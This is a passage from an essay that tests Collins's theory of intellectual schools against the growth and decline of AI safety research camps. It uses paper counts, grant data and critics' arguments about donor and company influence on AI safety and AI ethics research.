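But the companies did not write most of the papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found only 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, across all safety subjects. The preprint search found 1,317 safety papers in 2022 and 2023 alone. The two counts used different rules, but that can't explain so large a gap. Universities and government research grants probably paid many of the other authors, who could also use models and tools that the companies had released.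 So interpretability did have material support, mostly from outside the grants that people usually count.

The number of papers also depends heavily on the search. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched the academic database Scopus for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers at three publication venues in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase. All the counts rise steeply, so the growth is real, but any figure for papers per dollar is close to meaningless.

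Grants for evaluations are roughly in line with the number of papers, though partly because the dataset counts the entire budgets of government institutes as evaluations funding.

Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* between 2020 and 2025, but its number of papers stayed very small and did not fall. The ten conferences in that count accepted 6,946 papers in 2020, of which 0.5%, or about 35, were on safety, and 17.6% of those is about six. In 2025 they accepted 20,160 papers, of which 6.4%, or about 1,290, were on safety, and 0.6% of those is about eight. Over the same period, interpretability grew from about 19 papers to about 420. Agent foundations researchers also published much of their work on their own websites and forums, so MIRI's falling research budget is probably a better sign of the camp's decline than these paper counts.

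Training from human feedback is the opposite case. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce answers the second rates highly. Safety researchers including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike helped develop the method in 2017. AI companies adopted it because it made chatbots more useful, and it became standard practice. The number of papers on it grew 71-fold in four years, though part of that growth is due to the search also counting papers on newer, related methods.

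The idea of using human feedback has been very successful, but it no longer belongs to a camp. Someone can use it to make a shopping assistant more polite without caring about superintelligence. Collins's account barely covers this outcome, in which a school loses an idea because everyone else adopts it. Commercial demand clearly drove the method's spread, and philanthropists hardly needed to pay for it.

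The dataset has serious weaknesses. It records $764 million in only 79 entries, so many small grants are missing. The compiler collected recent years in much more detail than early ones and widened some searches as the project went on. The compiler also describes the reasons given for each camp's rise or fall as interpretation. The figures can show which subjects grew, but not that a particular grant caused a particular increase.

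### What each explanation predicts

If grants drive growth, papers should increase a year or two after the money arrives, mainly in the subjects that received it. Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants offer a rough test, since most of its technical safety money went to evaluations. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that its other technical grants had fallen significantly, and an Open Philanthropy grantmaker agreed with most of the analysis. Yet interpretability papers rose from 257 to 657 the next year.

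So the largest donor's grants were probably not what limited interpretability. This is only a rough test because the analysis sorted most grants by name, with some admitted errors. Earlier grants may also have paid for some of the 2025 papers, and Open Philanthropy spent far more on technical research in 2025.

A second possibility is that language models made some work possible and other work seem obsolete. In that case, many subjects should change soon after good models become available, no matter who pays. The dates fit this explanation better. Papers on human feedback increased more than sixfold in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, faster than most grant programmes could have hired people. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* gives a similar explanation for interpretability, that people have more reason to understand models used in medicine, law and national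 security.

Language models may also explain why agent foundations stopped attracting interest. The models did not make it easier to prove theorems about ideal agents, and the success of large neural networks made such theorems look less relevant to the AI systems people were likely to build. MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in their main research directions by the end of 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3 but two years before ChatGPT.

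Funders may also pick camps that are already succeeding, in which case good results and a reputation should come before the money. Evaluations fit this fairly well, since the Alignment Research Center had a team testing models in 2022, before any government opened a safety institute. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving, but also that he and his colleagues had been "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. A donor who waits for such projects will mostly fund groups that already exist. But those groups may exist because the same donor paid for their founders' training years earlier, so money can both follow a camp's success and help cause it.

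Sometimes a donor and researchers change direction at about the same time. In its 2025 call for technical research, Open Philanthropy starred its favourite topics, including practical uses of a model's internal workings. It set a high bar for work on designing models that are easier to understand. A month after the call opened, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also turned towards practical tasks, though it did not depend on grants. The donor and the company's researchers were probably reacting to the same evidence.

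The last explanation is that talented people attract both money and attention. If so, funding and papers should follow these people when they change employer or subject. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe influence shifting away from MIRI in 2015 and 2016, towards people who were less pessimistic about making AI safe and expected more gradual progress. They name the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Amodei and Christiano each led OpenAI's safety team for a time. Amodei then co-founded Anthropic and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, and both organizations soon became influential.

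The effect of the people is hard to separate from the effect of the money here, because Karnofsky controlled a large part of the money. He had published his criticisms of MIRI in 2012, before Open Philanthropy had an AI programme, so his opinion did not come from the money, but the money probably helped it spread.

Campos and Schiff also recount an argument over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up dangerous AI progress. Defenders reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps slightly earlier than planned. Much the same question, whether the money would have come from someone else, applies to every camp. A grant makes the most difference to a subject that nobody else would fund, so donors probably had much more influence on macrostrategy and agent foundations than on interpretability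 or training from human feedback.

### Did a few donors decide what the field believes?

Some critics argue that a few rich donors built a field in which all the camps, not just the winning one, take the danger of superintelligence for granted.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made this case most carefully in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe AI safety as a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. It sustains itself through online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. In their example, a student worried about the ethics of AI joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows forum debates, and takes a job building language models.

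Donors have paid for many of the steps on that path. None of these steps requires changing an expert's mind, because people who find the ideas implausible can leave at each stage. This fits evidence from other sciences that money changes who enters a field more easily than it changes what established researchers study. If the people who disagreed left early, the field's agreement about the danger is weaker evidence than it looks.

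Ahmed and colleagues credit the FTX fund with helping to bring the community's ideas into the mainstream in 2022, but they also say the community was "still going strong" after the fund collapsed. If so, FTX's money either wasn't very important or had already had its effect.

Campos and Schiff also think money shaped the field. They put Open Philanthropy's AI grants at $330 million by 2023 and consider the grants' importance "difficult to overstate", because the donor could express its preferences through training, conferences, fellowships and new organizations. They suspect that friendships between safety advocates and AI company leaders made some funders unwilling to support work hostile to the industry. That may have been true when they wrote, but Moskovitz's later $10 million gift to MIRI, which wants governments to suspend frontier AI research, makes it less convincing.

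Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in a 2024 paper, which Jaiswal (2025) summarizes in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They trace seven overlapping ideologies, which they call TESCREAL, back to the eugenics movement and argue that these drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. The seven include transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres say that billionaires such as Musk, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Marc Andreessen have together put tens of billions of dollars into these ideologies. DAIR, Gebru's own institute, adds on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the people building this technology use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

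Most of the tens of billions cannot be grants for alignment research, since Manifund's count of AI safety grants, the broadest, comes to $3.5 billion. Much of the money behind general-purpose AI came from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which could expect to profit from it whatever they thought about the distant future. The donors also include people on opposite sides of the AI risk debate. Moskovitz supports a campaign to halt advanced AI, while Andreessen, a venture capitalist, opposes most regulation of it. Torres answers that the two sides have nearly identical visions of the future. Even if they do, a shared vision does not explain why one alignment camp grew and another did not.

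An idea's history also cannot settle whether the idea is true. A eugenicist could have been right that machines might one day escape human control. The history is more useful for explaining which harms people in the field tend to overlook.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports interviews with 17 experts held between March 2023 and February 2024, offers some evidence that the field is not uniform. The experts were more divided than an outsider might guess. The interviewer asked them for their own views and told them to avoid deferring to others, which probably brought out more disagreement than they would show at work. But the critics could accept all of this, because people can disagree about which research would prevent a catastrophe while sharing the assumption that catastrophe is the right thing to worry about.

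The field's separation from universities may also have shielded its assumptions from criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided some of academia's problems by building their own intellectual community, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Outsiders are less likely to challenge a claim that first appears on a forum where most readers already accept its premises. Donors helped pay for those forums, though the researchers had their own reasons for wanting them.

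A good test would compare the beliefs of donor-funded researchers with those of academics who began safety work after ChatGPT's release and were paid by their universities. If donors created the consensus, the academics should be noticeably less worried about superintelligence. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

### Company money and AI ethics

The best-known study of company influence, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), is about AI ethics. It compares large technology companies with tobacco companies, which paid for university research for decades while scientists were showing that smoking causes cancer. Most projects the tobacco industry's research council supported were unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The industry could point to this research as proof of its good intentions, and the research kept scientists busy with less threatening questions.

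Abdalla and Abdalla found 49 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto who had published at least one paper on AI ethics between January 2015 and April 2020. They could establish the funding of 33. Of these, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. When they also counted past jobs and support during graduate study, the total rose to 32 of the 33.

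The first figure would be 39% if none of the 16 professors with unknown funding had company money, and 71% if all of them did. The study also covers only rich universities, and it counts professors as working on ethics if they had even one paper on it.

Professors who worked on AI of any kind had almost exactly the same rate, 48 out of 83, or 58%. So companies do not appear to have singled out ethics researchers. They may have funded AI research in general, and some recipients also wrote about ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies intended to influence anyone, but they think money can change a researcher's views without either side intending it. They did not check whether funded professors reached different conclusions from the others.

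Companies may have the most influence over which subjects get studied. A company doesn't need to suppress research on a subject if it never hires anyone to do it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* identified three areas in which the leading companies had published little or nothing and were unlikely to gain much more incentive to publish. It found no paper in its scope specifically about multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when AI systems interact.

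De and colleagues (2026) argue that organizations with enough resources can also influence how the public and regulators understand "safety". *Whose Safety?* points out that most companies' safety frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not discrimination, with Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. It argues that these frameworks determine which tests people build, and therefore which research can get funded and published. That is plausible, though *Whose Safety?* measured papers and not their funding.

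In Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors of a special journal issue on AI and power went further, writing that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. Abdalla and Abdalla's attack on company funding is a partial counterexample, because an established computing conference published it. But one published paper does not show how many others went unpublished.

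AI ethics seems to have no donor as dominant as Coefficient Giving, but that does not make it independent. Google, Microsoft and Facebook all sponsored FAccT, its leading conference, in at least two of its first three years. In 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation announced a joint $20 million programme for research on fairness in AI. Effective altruists spent roughly $40 million on AI safety that year, so the funding gap between the two fields may not have been very large then. It must be much larger now, though nobody appears to have added up the money for AI ethics.

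AI ethics grew alongside AI safety. *Whose Safety?* counts 138 papers at ethics conferences in 2020 and 459 in 2025. AI safety overtook ethics because its papers at the ten conferences increased roughly 37-fold from a very low starting point. Language models gave both fields new systems to study, so technology alone does not obviously explain why safety grew faster. Philanthropy might, but much of the increase in safety papers was in work on attacks and safeguards, which companies need for their products and governments want for security. Companies and governments probably mattered at least as much as donors worried about extinction.

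### How the five predictions did

This table scores the predictions drawn from Collins against the alignment cases. The evidence allows a clear score less often than one would like.

| Prediction | Case | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A school that loses its base loses members after a delay | Macrostrategy after Oxford's freeze | Fits | The institute emptied over about four years, and no host as large replaced it |
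| | FTX's grantees | Cannot tell | Most established groups found other money |
| | Agent foundations | Does not fit | MIRI's leaders lost confidence before they lost money |
| A school that grows quickly splits | Interpretability | Fits, weakly | Researchers disagree about what would count as success |
| | The 24 organizations founded in 2024 | Cannot tell | Most seem to be specialists, not rivals |
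| Shrinking schools ally or merge | Researchers from closed units at Eleos | Cannot tell | They share an employer, but not clearly a new position |
| | AI ethics and AI safety | Cannot tell | They did not ally, but neither was shrinking |
| A secure base protects a school from criticism | MIRI | Does not fit | It gave up most of its research programme with ample reserves |
| | Google DeepMind's interpretability team | Cannot tell | It dropped a method but kept its basic belief |
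| A new base favours the people who built it | Britain's safety institute | Fits | It hired from the camps that had called for such work |
| | The new market for outside auditors | Cannot tell | Companies have until 31 December to hire them |

MIRI's score on the fourth prediction is based on counting its mathematical research programme as its basic position, because that programme separated agent foundations from the other camps. Britain's institute fits less well than it appears to, because evaluations were already gaining support when it opened.

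Interpretability is the best candidate for a split. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the subject, finds that even people who study neural networks for the sake of safety have different research priorities and have not settled what a successful result would look like, so they disagree about more than how to divide the work. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* describes one side, which uses simple tools on urgent safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole network. But the page lists both Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic under this approach, even though their companies' teams had drawn different conclusions about how much detailed mapping is worth doing. Collins would expect the factions to recruit separately, but they do not yet seem to.

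The new organizations of 2024 are weaker evidence. Several, including Goodfire, Transluce and Simplex, work on interpretability, while others, such as Gray Swan and Palisade Research, work on security or evaluations. They could all be right, since they mostly work on different problems. The dataset lists only seven organizations founded in 2025. That would be odd if a growing field were steadily breaking up, but the compiler also covered 2024 more thoroughly than any other year.

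Real alliances among weakened camps are hard to find. Campos and Schiff consider AI ethics a much more natural ally for AI safety than the AI companies, but say that competition for attention and funding left resentment on both sides. The two sides wanted something similar from the companies but could not campaign together. In 2022 Gebru's institute was planning a "Slow AI" movement. Yet the next year, Gebru and other ethics researchers severely criticized the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a pause in AI development, for emphasizing extinction.

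AI safety's most successful alliance was with the AI industry. In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This alliance doesn't fit Collins's prediction that weak schools combine to survive, because AI safety was already growing and its new partners were much richer.

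MIRI's turn towards campaigning looks like a merger of two ideas: its old argument about superintelligence and the demand for a halt, which other groups were already making. MIRI was not short of money at the time, so a loss of funding does not explain the change.
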